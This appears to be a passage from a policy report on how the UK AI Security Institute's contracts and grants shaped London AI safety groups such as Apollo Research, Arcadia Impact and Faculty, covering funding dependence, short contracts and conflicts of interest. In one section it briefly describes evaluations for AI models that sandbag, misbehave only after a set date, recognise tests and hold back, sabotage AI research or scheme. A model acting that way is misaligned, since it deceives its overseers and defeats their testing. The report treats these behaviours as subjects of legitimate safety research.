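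The comparison is imperfect because the Taskforce worked with METR before it announced its partnership with Apollo. But METR apparently did not rely on contracts of any kind. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces figures from METR's American tax filings, it had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million. It reported no income from services, so it is very unlikely to have been selling evaluations to AISI that year. Contributions made up 99.7% of its revenue, and these may have included public money, since American filings can count government grants as contributions.

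A group could therefore concentrate on testing advanced models, and become large by the field's standards, without the British government paying for that work. This counts against the idea that Apollo needed AISI's contract to become an evaluations organisation. It is weaker evidence about why Apollo gave up most of its interpretability research, because METR had no comparable team.

The researchers who left Apollo are a better comparison on that point. Sharkey gives his affiliation as "Goodfire (London)", so at least part of the work stayed in the city. He and his colleagues continued the same line of research and published an improved version of their method within months. Goodfire has since extended the approach to complete language models. The company announced a further $150 million from investors, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

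The same people, working partly in the same city, kept to interpretability once someone else paid for it, so AISI's demand for tests evidently didn't prevent this. The source of money also mattered a great deal, since the work continued at Goodfire, a company with investors, after a nonprofit had failed to find a large enough donor. Those investors will expect a return, which could influence Goodfire's research at least as much as a government contract influenced Apollo's.

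### From safety to security

AISI's change of name in February 2025 provides another test. If London's groups took their direction from AISI, a change in its priorities should have shown up in their work soon afterwards.

But AISI was already buying security work before it was renamed, so its purchases changed less than its name did. By then, the Taskforce and AISI had awarded at least six contracts for cyber research and tests, worth about £3.7 million together. In January 2024 DSIT bought biology evaluations from FutureHouse, and that July it bought a biology benchmark. In its November 2024 notice for Faculty's study of safeguards, DSIT described AISI's mission as "to measure and improve the security of frontier AI systems". Part of Faculty's job was to help AISI understand how people might use models to commit crimes.

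The research agenda that AISI published under its new name lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help an attacker
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence, such as manipulation

Parts of the agenda described existing decisions. AISI said it would build cyber ranges imitating company networks and industrial systems, but it had awarded contracts for such ranges to SpecOpsInc and Hack the Box before the renaming. However, its plan to compare how well less-skilled people perform with and without AI came before a big purchase, the agreement with Prolific in August 2025.

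The clearest addition was societal resilience, which AISI called a new activity for 2025. It covers risks such as AI failures in critical infrastructure and labour market disruption, neither of which was among the dangers Kyle had used to explain the word "security". The contracts for RAND Europe's infrastructure study and Revelio Labs' jobs data, both described earlier, closely match these topics, but they did not go to London safety groups.

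The safety topics closest to Apollo's work remained on AISI's agenda after the change. AISI planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. It considered that a model might misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch, wait until a date after the test, or recognise the test and hold back. AISI was also studying probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Apollo's applied interpretability project had tested the same kind of tool. If Apollo's leaders were following AISI's priorities in spring 2025, they had a reason to keep some interpretability research.

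Money for safety research grew after the renaming. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months later. In July 2025 a Challenge Fund notice invited experts worldwide to fill gaps in AISI's priority areas with new tools, evaluations and mitigations (Contracts Finder, 2025). The fund also paid for CLTR's study of scheming, a loss-of-control topic. In May 2026 AISI published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

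There is no clear example of a London supplier changing course because AISI was renamed. Rethink Priorities was building cyber tests by December 2024, before it won AISI's larger contract for cyber and autonomy evaluations. Also in December 2024, Apollo planned to test next whether models could sabotage AI research, and then to design controls for models that might be scheming. These plans suited AISI's later agenda well, but Apollo made them two months before the renaming.

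The change may have mattered more to groups that never became suppliers. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, to help evaluate its effects on society, but none of the six areas is devoted to discrimination. A London group that wanted to test models for unfair treatment would have found less to apply for in 2025, and if it gave up the idea, that decision would not appear in any register.

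### Rival explanations

Demand from AI developers explains Apollo's focus on testing better than demand from the British government does. By the end of 2024, Apollo had more partnerships with AI companies than with any other kind of customer. When it became a company in January 2026, it gave fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations as a reason for the change, and put work with frontier AI companies first in its plans (Apollo Research, 2026).

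Developers' demand is hard to separate from the government's. A company that expects AISI to test its model has an incentive to have someone else look for problems first. The Bletchley summit and the political attention around it may also have made outside testing seem normal. So the government could have enlarged Apollo's market without paying for much of it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had used ARC Evals before the Taskforce had any evaluation partners, so the government can't have created that market.

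Philanthropic priorities probably mattered as well. Donors gave METR more than it spent in 2024, so they were willing to fund evaluations on a large scale. Apollo had seven philanthropic funders by May 2024 but struggled to find the large, lasting commitments it wanted. Nobody outside Apollo knows how its donors divided their support between testing and interpretability. No donor is known to have cited government interest as a reason to prefer testing, but if it did influence some of them, British policy would have had another indirect effect.

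The founders planned the testing from the start, so their own views explain how it began. Those views explain less well why Apollo gave up most of its research into the inside of models in 2025. The founders had always thought evaluators would need to look inside models, and after the disappointing results of 2024 Apollo tried a new method and was cautiously optimistic about it. This timing suggests that money and focus mattered more to the decision than lost faith in the science.

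A wider change in the field may have contributed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved over the previous year from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving practical safety problems with measurable results. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on models that notice when someone is testing them, in which a simple technique worked better than complex ones. Google DeepMind's team does not need British contracts to survive, so something other than AISI's spending must have caused its change of direction.

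But that team changed the kind of interpretability it did and stayed in the field, and investors were putting large sums into Goodfire. There was no general retreat from interpretability that could explain Apollo's decision. A growing preference for research with quick, measurable results might explain part of it.

Several of these causes probably combined. Apollo's founders always meant to do both kinds of research. Customers and donors were then easier to find for tests than for interpretability, which was becoming more expensive, and Goodfire offered the interpretability researchers a well-funded alternative. AISI was one of the customers for tests, but probably not the most important.

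### Work created and work enlarged

The government almost certainly did not create Apollo's interest in testing or policy, because Apollo had written plans for both before the partnership began. It probably did increase the amount of testing, since AISI paid for deception evaluations that Apollo might otherwise have built later, in a different form, or with donors' money.

AISI's contract probably did not cause Apollo to abandon interpretability, but the evidence does not rule it out. Apollo has not published its income from AISI for 2024 or 2025, or how many of its staff worked for each customer. If AISI turned out to have paid for a third of the evaluations team in early 2025, for example, its role in the decision would look considerably larger.

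Government money may have influenced other organisations more than it influenced Apollo. Without the Challenge Fund, CLTR might still have written about deceptive AI but would have been less likely to build an observatory to track it. Faculty was already an established AI firm when the Taskforce hired it, and AISI later gave it two more contracts for research on advanced models. Government demand could have created that part of its business, but it is unclear how much similar work Faculty had done before September 2023.

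Arcadia Impact is the most likely case of government demand creating a line of work. Inspect Evals, the library of tests it works on, is built around AISI's software. Without AISI, Arcadia might have found other technical projects for its engineers, but it could not have built this one.

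## What it means to rely on one government customer

Arcadia Impact's engineers maintained Inspect Evals for one paying customer, AISI. In autumn 2025 they asked for enough money to double their team, and AISI offered enough for a slightly smaller one.

An organisation depends on a single customer if losing that customer would force it to shrink, close or change its work. This dependence can weaken the organisation long before the customer leaves, because both sides know what would happen if the customer left.

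### How a dominant buyer sets the terms

AISI is not quite a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market, since AI companies and other governments also pay for tests of advanced models. But a supplier that maintains tests written for AISI's own software may have no other buyer in practice.

The price of a contract is normally at least what the supplier could earn elsewhere and at most what it would cost the buyer to hire someone else or go without. If the supplier has no other potential customers, the lower limit drops to the minimum that keeps its team together. The buyer can then push the price down, ask for more work for the same fee, or offer a three-month contract when the supplier needs a year.

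Specialisation makes this worse. Suppose a team spends £30,000 learning a buyer's systems and building tools for them. It expects a £120,000 contract that will require £80,000 in wages, leaving a profit of £10,000. Once the team has spent the £30,000, the buyer offers only £85,000. The team will lose £25,000 overall if it accepts and £30,000 if it refuses, so it accepts. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and the usual protection is a long contract signed before the supplier invests.

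A buyer that behaves like this too often will run out of suppliers. The risk for AISI is greater in chemistry and biology, where few firms bid, than in cyber work, where many do.

Individual testers' skills are easier to sell than the example suggests. Apollo Research said in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that, after a three-month trial, it was dropping the testing software it had developed over the previous year and would build all new tests on AISI's Inspect. AISI noted in June 2026 that other government institutions had adopted Inspect too. An engineer who learns Inspect on an AISI contract can use it in many other jobs. Because Inspect is free and open source, Apollo could keep using it if AISI stopped being a customer.

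When a contract ends, a nonprofit can't find new work as easily as its staff can. A good engineer may find another job within weeks, and the nonprofit loses the people who understand its tests. If it has already given the tests away, it may not be able to sell them either.

### The funding gap at Inspect Evals

Researchers often publish tests whose code nobody maintains. For the Inspect Evals library, Arcadia's engineers brought such tests up to standard, reviewed volunteers' contributions and fixed bugs. The library held more than 70 evaluations in July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025). By September it held more than 90, and each new one added to the upkeep.

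AISI had paid Arcadia to manage the library since January 2025. In autumn 2025 Arcadia appealed for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. In the appeal, it said it expected £53,000 from AISI for September to November. It had asked to grow from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but AISI's money would cover only 1.2. Arcadia attributed the shortfall to "organisational budget constraints", presumably AISI's, and a new requirement to include VAT in the contract's value.

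VAT, a 20% sales tax that suppliers usually add to their price, probably explains most of the cut. Under the new terms, Arcadia kept £100 of every £120 that AISI paid and owed the other £20 in tax. If the total had stayed the same, the tax alone would have reduced a team of 1.5 to 1.25. The budget constraints mattered mainly because they ruled out the expansion. The tax went back to the Treasury, so the government as a whole paid a sixth less than the contract's total value.

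Arcadia had promised contributors a first response to proposed code changes within three days. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, presumably per week, to meet its response standards more than 80% of the time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. Some prominent users also wanted urgent help within about 24 hours, so Arcadia tried to keep some staff time free. Arcadia had proposed the standards itself, so AISI did not dictate the whole scope of the work, but AISI's budget determined whether Arcadia could meet them.

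The shortfall of about £37,000 was 0.06% of AISI's budget for the year. One AISI researcher described the library as "core to the work I do", and five AISI staff wrote statements supporting the appeal. One AISI team had funded the project from the start and may have had no more to spend, so possibly nobody at AISI was trying to push the price down. A small supplier's income can depend on one team's budget even when the institute as a whole has plenty of money.

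METR, RAND and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also used Inspect Evals, but it had only one paying customer because anyone could download it free. Arcadia couldn't raise money by threatening to withhold it. This makes the library an extreme case of reliance on one customer. A group that sells private tests to AISI could offer similar ones to an AI company.

Donors supplied the full $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, gave $10,000 from money he distributes on behalf of others, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should support the library in the long term. So the head of one AISI supplier helped cover a shortfall in another supplier's government contract. Donations like these could weaken suppliers' bargaining position, because a customer that expects donors to cover shortfalls has less reason to pay the full cost.

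### Measuring the dependence

AISI's £53,000 made up the whole of the project's expected budget before the appeal and 59% of the £90,000 it had afterwards. Economists often summarise this kind of dependence with a concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares of income:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one funder's share, written as a fraction. A single funder gives an index of 1, and ten equal funders give 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

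| Funding for September to November 2025 | AISI's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's contract alone | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| With the donations, counting all donors as one | 59% | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| With the donations, counting donors separately | 59% | About 0.4 | About 2.5 |

For the middle row, the calculation is 0.589² + 0.411² = 0.35 + 0.17 = 0.52. Even with hundreds of small donors, the index could not have fallen below 0.35, because AISI's share alone contributes that much.

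The first row slightly overstates the dependence, because Arcadia sometimes paid contractors from its own budget to cover what AISI's contract didn't. If Arcadia had added £5,000 that autumn, for example, AISI's share before the appeal would have been 91% and the index 0.84.

The fall in the index exaggerates how much safer the project became. The index counts a one-off donation the same as a regular payment, but without further donations the index would have gone back to about 1 in December. Arcadia knew this, and called the donation "bridge funding" while it looked for more varied income.

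### What happened to the library

AISI was still paying Arcadia to maintain the library, according to an online comment posted no later than April 2026 by Jay Bailey, a former AISI researcher whom Arcadia had hired as technical lead. But Bailey added that Arcadia was restructuring and that future hiring was uncertain.

On 8 May 2026 the library stopped accepting code for new tests. It had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that "maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was not sustainable". Outside developers now keep their tests in their own repositories and submit a short file that tells users where to find them. New tests no longer go through the library's lengthy quality checks, so users have to do more of the checking, which users at AISI and CAISI had already complained of wasting time on in September 2025.

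The maintainers gave largely technical reasons for this change. Different tests need different versions of the same software, so updating one can break another. Helm charts, a much larger open-source collection, had abandoned a single package for similar reasons. AISI's budget therefore doesn't fully explain the change. A team of three might have postponed it, but probably not for long.

The library survived its funding gap, but by November 2026, a year after appealing for money to maintain it, Arcadia was no longer its maintainer. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the listing for a release on 23 November, names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer. The maintainers now accept code changes only from contributors they have approved in advance. It is unclear who pays Generality Labs for this work, or whether the nonprofit grew out of Arcadia's engineering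 team.

### What accounts reveal about other groups

Inspect Evals was only one of Arcadia's projects, and Arcadia as a whole depended less on AISI. It had delivered about £110,000 of work under its AISI contracts before the autumn appeal. Adding the £53,000 brings its AISI income from January to November 2025 to about £160,000. That would be about a third of Arcadia's total income if the total was £500,000, or 16% if it was £1 million.

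Arcadia's accounts do not yet settle the matter. The Charity Commission's *ARCADIA IMPACT* dates its registration as a charity to 27 February 2025. The entry showed no accounts in April 2026, and a June copy, also titled *ARCADIA IMPACT*, still contained no financial figures. Charities have ten months after the end of a financial year to file accounts, so this isn't suspicious. The AISI contract began the month before the registration, so presumably another legal body signed it, which could be one reason searches for an award notice in Arcadia's name found nothing.

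*learnings from starting an ai safety research team* describes an eight-person Arcadia team in London that works closely with AISI's alignment researchers. If AISI also pays for some of that team's work, AISI provides a larger share of Arcadia's income than these figures suggest.

The estimates below combine the known awards with what is known of each group's other income.

| Organisation | Known or probable money from AISI | Estimated share of income | Why accounts may not settle it |
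|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Impact | About £160,000, January to November 2025 | Under half | No accounts available by June 2026 |
| Apollo | Probably £155,012 in 2024 | Under 14% of its first-year budget, unknown since | A fiscal sponsor held its money until 2026 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | One grant, probably £50,000 to £200,000 | Under half | Accounts need not list every funder |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | None known | Probably very small | It is legally part of the Nuffield Foundation |
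| Faculty | £1.84 million over three contracts | Probably small | Company accounts rarely name customers |
| Advai | £122,870 in 2023 | Unknown | Small companies can leave sales figures out of public accounts |

The "under half" estimates are based on the fact that the two nonprofits get most of their income from philanthropy. They are upper limits, and the true shares could be far lower.

AISI and its predecessor awarded Faculty £1.54 million in the financial year 2023/24. This was probably no more than a quarter of the firm's income, since its total sales would otherwise have been below about £6.2 million, which is unlikely for an established company with many other customers.

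Some of these groups get a larger share of their revenue from the government as a whole than from AISI alone. Faculty has long worked for other public bodies, and Advai sells to defence customers. Those customers might keep buying if AISI stopped, so the government's total share overstates the risk from one institute's decisions. It is more relevant to the risk of a general cut in public spending.

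Apollo Research's reliance on AISI is the hardest to estimate. Apollo left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation, an American type of company with a social purpose as well as shareholders. Private American companies generally do not publish accounts, so the change may not make its income from AISI any easier to find. Apollo reported growing demand at the time, which suggests that AISI's share of its income was falling, unless AISI's own purchases grew as fast.

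### Contracts that end on 31 March

The British government's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March. Departments get money for one year at a time and can carry only limited amounts into the next, so officials have a reason to finish projects, or at least pay for them, by the end of March.

Three of AISI's contracts from late 2024 fit this pattern. They started on different dates but all ended on 31 March 2025.

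| Supplier | Bids closed | Work began | Length | Average value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter Society | 9 October 2024 | 21 October | 23 weeks | £99,000 |
| Faculty | 16 September 2024 | 11 November | 20 weeks | £15,000 |
| Capgemini | 12 November 2024 | 19 December | 15 weeks | £127,000 |

Smarter Society started work on the evaluation fund only 12 days after DSIT's deadline for bids. Faculty waited eight weeks for DSIT to begin the safeguards study. Capgemini had the least time, because DSIT started its contract six days before Christmas and expected it to bring in a series of partners in the 15 weeks that remained.

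The schedule was probably even tighter for a small team working under one of the intermediaries. If Capgemini took a month to find a specialist team and agree terms, the team would have had about ten weeks to design a test, build it and respond to comments. It would have needed staff who were free in January, with no guaranteed work for them in April.

AISI can evidently commit money across two financial years, at least for larger suppliers. RAND Europe's infrastructure study ran from January to June 2026, and Frontier Economics' contract lasts until January 2027. Arcadia's three-month agreement ended in November, months before the March year-end. The year-end therefore does not fully explain AISI's short contracts.

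Short contracts encourage suppliers to hire freelancers, because people with other commitments can get through a gap between contracts more easily than full-time employees can. Arcadia's plan for Inspect Evals listed six people, most of them part-time. One engineer also had a job at an Australian bank, another was finishing a degree, and a third was going to spend four to eight hours a week on the library while also working for Anthropic.

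But this way of working does less to build expertise in London. Although AISI was paying a London nonprofit, at least three of the six lived in Australia.

### When ministers changed their minds about the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, a London charity and Britain's national institute for AI and data science, relies heavily on public money. In 2025 ministers pressed it to refocus on defence, and its future funding was in question.

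The Alan Turing Institute agreed to change. In its accounts for the year to March 2025, it wrote that the government had challenged it to do more on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technologies a country can control without relying on others (Alan Turing Institute, 2025). By October 2026 its chief executive, George Williamson, was publicly arguing that Britain needs its own AI because foreign suppliers could cut off access to theirs, according to Stan (2026) in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*.

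Ministers were probably not the only cause of the change. The institute was also reorganising itself around fewer, larger projects. It had faced heavy criticism of its performance, and some critics wanted it to close. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported on 30 November that a midterm review has since found "positive progress" on value for money. Williamson may also have supported sovereign AI whatever ministers wanted.

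AISI's small suppliers face the same risk as the Turing, because ministers can decide they want different work. But the Turing's size and status gave it some protection. It could drop some projects and keep others, and closing a national institute named after a famous mathematician would have embarrassed the government. A group with one contract has no other work to sustain it when the contract ends, and few people outside the field would notice if it closed.

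The pressure on a small supplier would also be harder to see. Ministers had to push the Turing to change its programme, and journalists and academics could argue about whether they were right. AISI can redirect a small supplier without asking it to change anything, by letting one contract expire and advertising a different one. The supplier then has to decide whether to bid.

Some small groups are less dependent on government money than the Turing. Apollo can sell its tests to AI companies if AISI no longer wants them, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has funding from the Nuffield Foundation. The Turing would struggle to replace the state's funding on the scale it needs.

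Charity law offers limited protection. Trustees must use a charity's resources for its stated purposes, and Arcadia's include educating the public about catastrophic risks, particularly those from AI. Its trustees therefore could not turn it into a general defence contractor to please a customer. But those purposes cover almost any research AISI is likely to buy, so they would do little to preserve a particular line of work.

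### A new host and a larger budget

AISI's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office is likely to affect suppliers mainly through delays. Existing contracts normally continue when a public body moves between departments, but new orders may take longer while another commercial team takes over the paperwork and learns what AISI needs. No London supplier is so far known to have lost money because of the move.

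Even a short delay between contracts is expensive for a small group. The full Inspect Evals team cost about £30,000 a month in autumn 2025. If a new contract had started two months late, Arcadia would have needed about £60,000 from donors or its reserves to keep the team together, more than AISI was paying for the whole three months.

The extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced for AISI in October 2026 could increase its spending on contracts. DSIT's known contract awards in 2025/26 had a face value of about 17% of AISI's budget. If the new money adds £40 million a year and AISI spends the same proportion on contracts, suppliers would receive about £6.8 million more each year. London safety nonprofits have received between zero and 35% of the money in the published awards. If their share stays in that range, they would gain at most about £2.4 million a year between them.

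More AISI funding would make some groups both richer and more dependent on AISI. A nonprofit might get £200,000 a year from AISI and £300,000 from one foundation. If AISI doubles its payment, the nonprofit's income rises by 40%, and AISI's share of that income rises from 40% to 57%. The concentration index barely changes, falling from 0.52 to 0.51, because it doesn't depend on which funder is larger. But if AISI then withdrew, the nonprofit would have to support a much bigger staff on the same £300,000 as before.

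Selling to both AISI and the government's planned cyber centre would help protect a testing group if a single AISI team ran out of money. It would offer less protection against a change of government or a round of spending cuts, since the Treasury funds both customers.

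## Freedom to criticise and conflicts of interest

A supplier might keep quiet about the government's failings because its contract requires silence, or because it hopes to win another contract. The formal rules mostly protect particular information rather than restrict a supplier's general opinions.

### Contract terms

Crown Commercial Service, which set up the RM6200 purchasing system, uses standard core terms for agreements of this kind, though a department can vary them for an individual order. Under the standard terms, each side must keep the other's confidential information secret, and the supplier needs the buyer's approval before publicising the contract in any way. The buyer owns any new intellectual property, and the supplier may use it only to do the work.

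If a firm working for AISI finds that a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards, it can't publish the finding without permission, just as RAND Europe couldn't publish its infrastructure study without the government's agreement. But the firm could still publish an article arguing that Britain needs an AI law, as long as the article relied on public evidence.

One of the core terms is more threatening to critics, because it lets the buyer end the contract immediately if the supplier embarrasses it, brings it into disrepute or diminishes public trust in it. A court might well decide that an argument about legislation does none of these things, but a nonprofit with eight staff could hardly afford the court case. The buyer also has easier ways to drop a critic. It can normally end an order on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, or not offer another. There is no known case of AISI or DSIT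 using any of these powers to punish criticism.

British whistleblowing law gives individual workers some protection, but a supplier has no equivalent right as an organisation. An employer can't enforce an agreement that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as telling a regulator about a danger to health or safety.

### Grant terms and charity law

AISI doesn't let grant recipients spend its money on lobbying. The government's standard grant terms define lobbying as paying a firm or the recipient's own staff to try to influence Parliament, the government, political parties or legislation. Recipients can normally use a grant to give evidence to a select committee, answer a relevant consultation, or offer evidence-based advice that fits the grant's purpose. Ministers proposed a broader ban in 2016 but dropped it after charities objected that it would gag them.

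The restriction applies only to the grant money. CLTR could campaign for an AI law with a donor's money while AISI paid for CLTR's observatory, provided CLTR kept the two budgets separate. A group funded only by the grant would be free to lobby in theory but would have no money for it.

Charity law in England and Wales also allows a charity to campaign to change the law if this supports its charitable purposes. It may not support a political party, exist for a political purpose, or make political activity its only continuing work. Arcadia Impact, whose purposes include educating the public about catastrophic risks from AI, could therefore argue for legislation to reduce them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which is part of a charity, regularly criticises government policy.

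Faculty and Advai are companies, so these limits don't apply to them. Apollo was under an American fiscal sponsor until January 2026, and American tax law limits how much a charity can lobby for legislation. Apollo may therefore have had a reason unrelated to AISI to be careful about calling for new laws.

### The disagreement over an AI law

Ministers and their critics openly disagreed about binding law in autumn 2026, which makes it a useful test of whether suppliers speak freely. Narayan (2026) told the Commons business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), he said at the Labour conference soon afterwards that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

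Narayan argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Breese reports that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the legal position, since a developer that trained on unlicensed material would risk being sued but was unlikely to be committing a crime.

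The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a very different view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. It called for an AI Safety Bill and a regulator separate from AISI. It thought Britain might need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws on known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The gaps it listed included independent verification of companies' safety claims and the power to halt a model's deployment.

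None of the six main London suppliers gave oral evidence at the hearing on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists 11 witnesses: four researchers or former insiders, four developer representatives and three officials. One of the researchers was Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI who had co-founded Resolution. The committee chose its oral witnesses, so the suppliers' absence doesn't show that they were afraid to appear. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) stressed the testimony of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and a London testing firm would not have fitted that panel.

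### What paid and unpaid groups have said

The table compares public positions taken before and during the dispute.

| Organisation | Known government support | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | None from AISI | The government's approach is "chronically insufficient" |
| GovAI | No known government client for its proposal | Britain should have a flexible regulator for advanced AI |
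| CLTR | AISI grant | Companies should monitor and disclose serious incidents |
| Apollo | AISI contract | Evaluations are not enough, and evaluators should eventually need certification |
| Faculty | AISI and other government contracts | The most powerful systems may eventually have to be banned (2023) |
| Advai | AISI and defence contracts | No prominent position on a frontier AI law |
| Arcadia Impact | AISI contracts | No prominent position on a frontier AI law |

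The bluntest criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which AISI isn't known to pay. Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* records Lord Holmes quoting the institute in a House of Lords debate in June 2026. The institute had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient" and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

The paid groups did speak out, though. In June 2024 CLTR called the lack of an incident reporting system a gap in British regulation. AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, later gave CLTR its grant, so the criticism evidently didn't disqualify it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, made his remark about a possible ban to the BBC in June 2023, three months before the firm's first Taskforce contract. Faculty already had other government customers by then.

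In its policy positions, Apollo Research told governments that evaluations alone could not assure the safety of an AI system. This was an awkward message for AISI, whose core product is evaluations, and for Apollo, which sells them. Apollo also wanted governments to be able to stop using evaluations, or even evaluators, that didn't work. It was willing to discuss international treaties and cross-border licensing regimes, but its policy positions do not call for a British AI law.

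Financial interest could also lead a supplier to support regulation. A law requiring outside testing would bring Apollo, Advai and Faculty more customers, and the committee described AI assurance as a possible export industry. A testing firm that calls for such a law may believe in it, but it also stands to profit. Fear of losing AISI's custom could explain a firm's silence, but the firm also has a commercial reason to speak up.

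A small technical team may have no interest in legislation, may agree with ministers that a law would be premature, or may prefer to make its case in private, as Apollo has done with MPs and officials. An organisation's field also matters. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate government action. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI had harmed, which are much closer to the Ada Lovelace Institute's work than to Apollo's.

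The comparison is therefore consistent with some self-censorship but can't establish it. Better evidence would be a group that called for a law, took AISI's money, and then stopped calling for the law while the government still disagreed. No London supplier is known to have done this.

AISI's directors have since made public criticism less risky by warning Burnham in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which the prime minister replied with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. Burnham presented these as the start of a conversation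 and did not promise a bill. A supplier that wants outside checks on developers can now quote the prime minister, but calling for a regulator still means asking the government to go further than it has.

### Faculty's many customers

Faculty's difficulty is that it has so many clients with an interest in AI. According to Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*, the firm had at least £26.6 million in government contracts, with customers including the NHS and the education department. Its awards from AISI and the Taskforce equal about 7% of that sum. Faculty could survive losing AISI as a client, but it had a strong interest in the government staying enthusiastic about AI, and a worrying test result might dampen that enthusiasm.

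The newspaper's main concern was Faculty's military work. It reported that Faculty was developing AI for drones, and cited its partnership with Hadean, a British start-up, on identifying subjects and tracking moving objects.

Andrew van der Lem, who leads Faculty's defence work, responded to a Guardian story that made similar criticisms in an interview with Coulter (2025), *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*. He said that many readers had treated the story as "an advert" for a British company helping to protect Britain. He also said that Faculty works only with countries allied to the UK and lets staff opt out of defence projects, and estimated that dozens might do so. The defence team had grown from nothing to about 70 people in four years, in a company of roughly 400.

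His reply addresses the objection that an AI company should not do military work, but not the worry that a firm selling AI to many departments may be reluctant to tell one of them that AI is unsafe. He did mention the danger of a chatbot that users could trick into explaining how to build a dirty bomb. Faculty studied similar weaknesses for AISI, so its defence and safety interests coincided in this case.

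Faculty's ties to AI companies are a more direct conflict of interest for a tester. Coulter reported in March 2025 that Faculty had a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral, in which each would help introduce the other to potential clients. Faculty's study of commercial safeguards for AISI ran until the end of that month. If the study covered Mistral's models, which is unclear, Faculty was assessing a business partner. Faculty had also been a partner of OpenAI since 2023, helping businesses to use its models.

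Faculty also had a link to AISI's leadership, because Ian Hogarth owned a stake in the company when he became chair of the Taskforce. He sold it, although his agreement with the government didn't require him to. He also sold his stakes in Anthropic and two other AI companies, which the agreement did cover.

Faculty is no longer an independent company. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported the agreed sale on 6 January but gave no price. Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March that it had completed the purchase and that Warner had become Accenture's chief technology officer while continuing to run Faculty.

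Faculty's sale to Accenture increases the potential for conflict. Accenture had already announced large partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, in December 2025. If AISI hired Faculty again, its supplier's parent company would be earning money by helping businesses adopt those models. The standard core terms let a buyer end a contract if the supplier changes owner without approval, but Faculty's last known AISI contract finished a year before the sale, so AISI probably had no contract to end.

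### Apollo's rules

Apollo is far more specialised than Faculty, and it has published rules for handling conflicts. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four:

- Apollo refuses work if its pay depends on the result.
- It does not take separate grants or investments from organisations for which it runs, or expects to run, evaluations.
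- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation that Apollo is evaluating must stay out of that evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate. This makes sense as a safeguard, because a customer that pays that rate has less claim to gratitude than a donor. The ban on investments has mattered more since Apollo became a company, because developers might otherwise buy shares in their own evaluator.

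Apollo wrote these rules mainly with developers in mind. When AISI is the client, the organisation under evaluation is usually still a developer, and the recusal rule would not stop someone who hoped for a job at AISI from working on the contract. The rule on grants is broader and, read literally, would also prevent Apollo from taking a Challenge Fund grant while it ran evaluations for AISI. The rule is less clear on pooled money, such as Apollo's grant from the Frontier Model Forum's fund, which developers support.

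No rule limits how much of Apollo's income can come from one customer, and Apollo does not promise to disclose each customer's share. The ban on outcome-based pay covers the fee for a particular job, but a client that dislikes the result can still choose not to hire Apollo again. Apollo also has no separate rule for a government that wants to suppress a finding or objects to criticism of its policy. It promises to communicate its research truthfully to governments, companies and the public, but it treats every new project as highly confidential by default, and someone must make the case for sharing more. That default is sensible for dangerous research, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Apollo withheld a result for safety or to keep a client happy.

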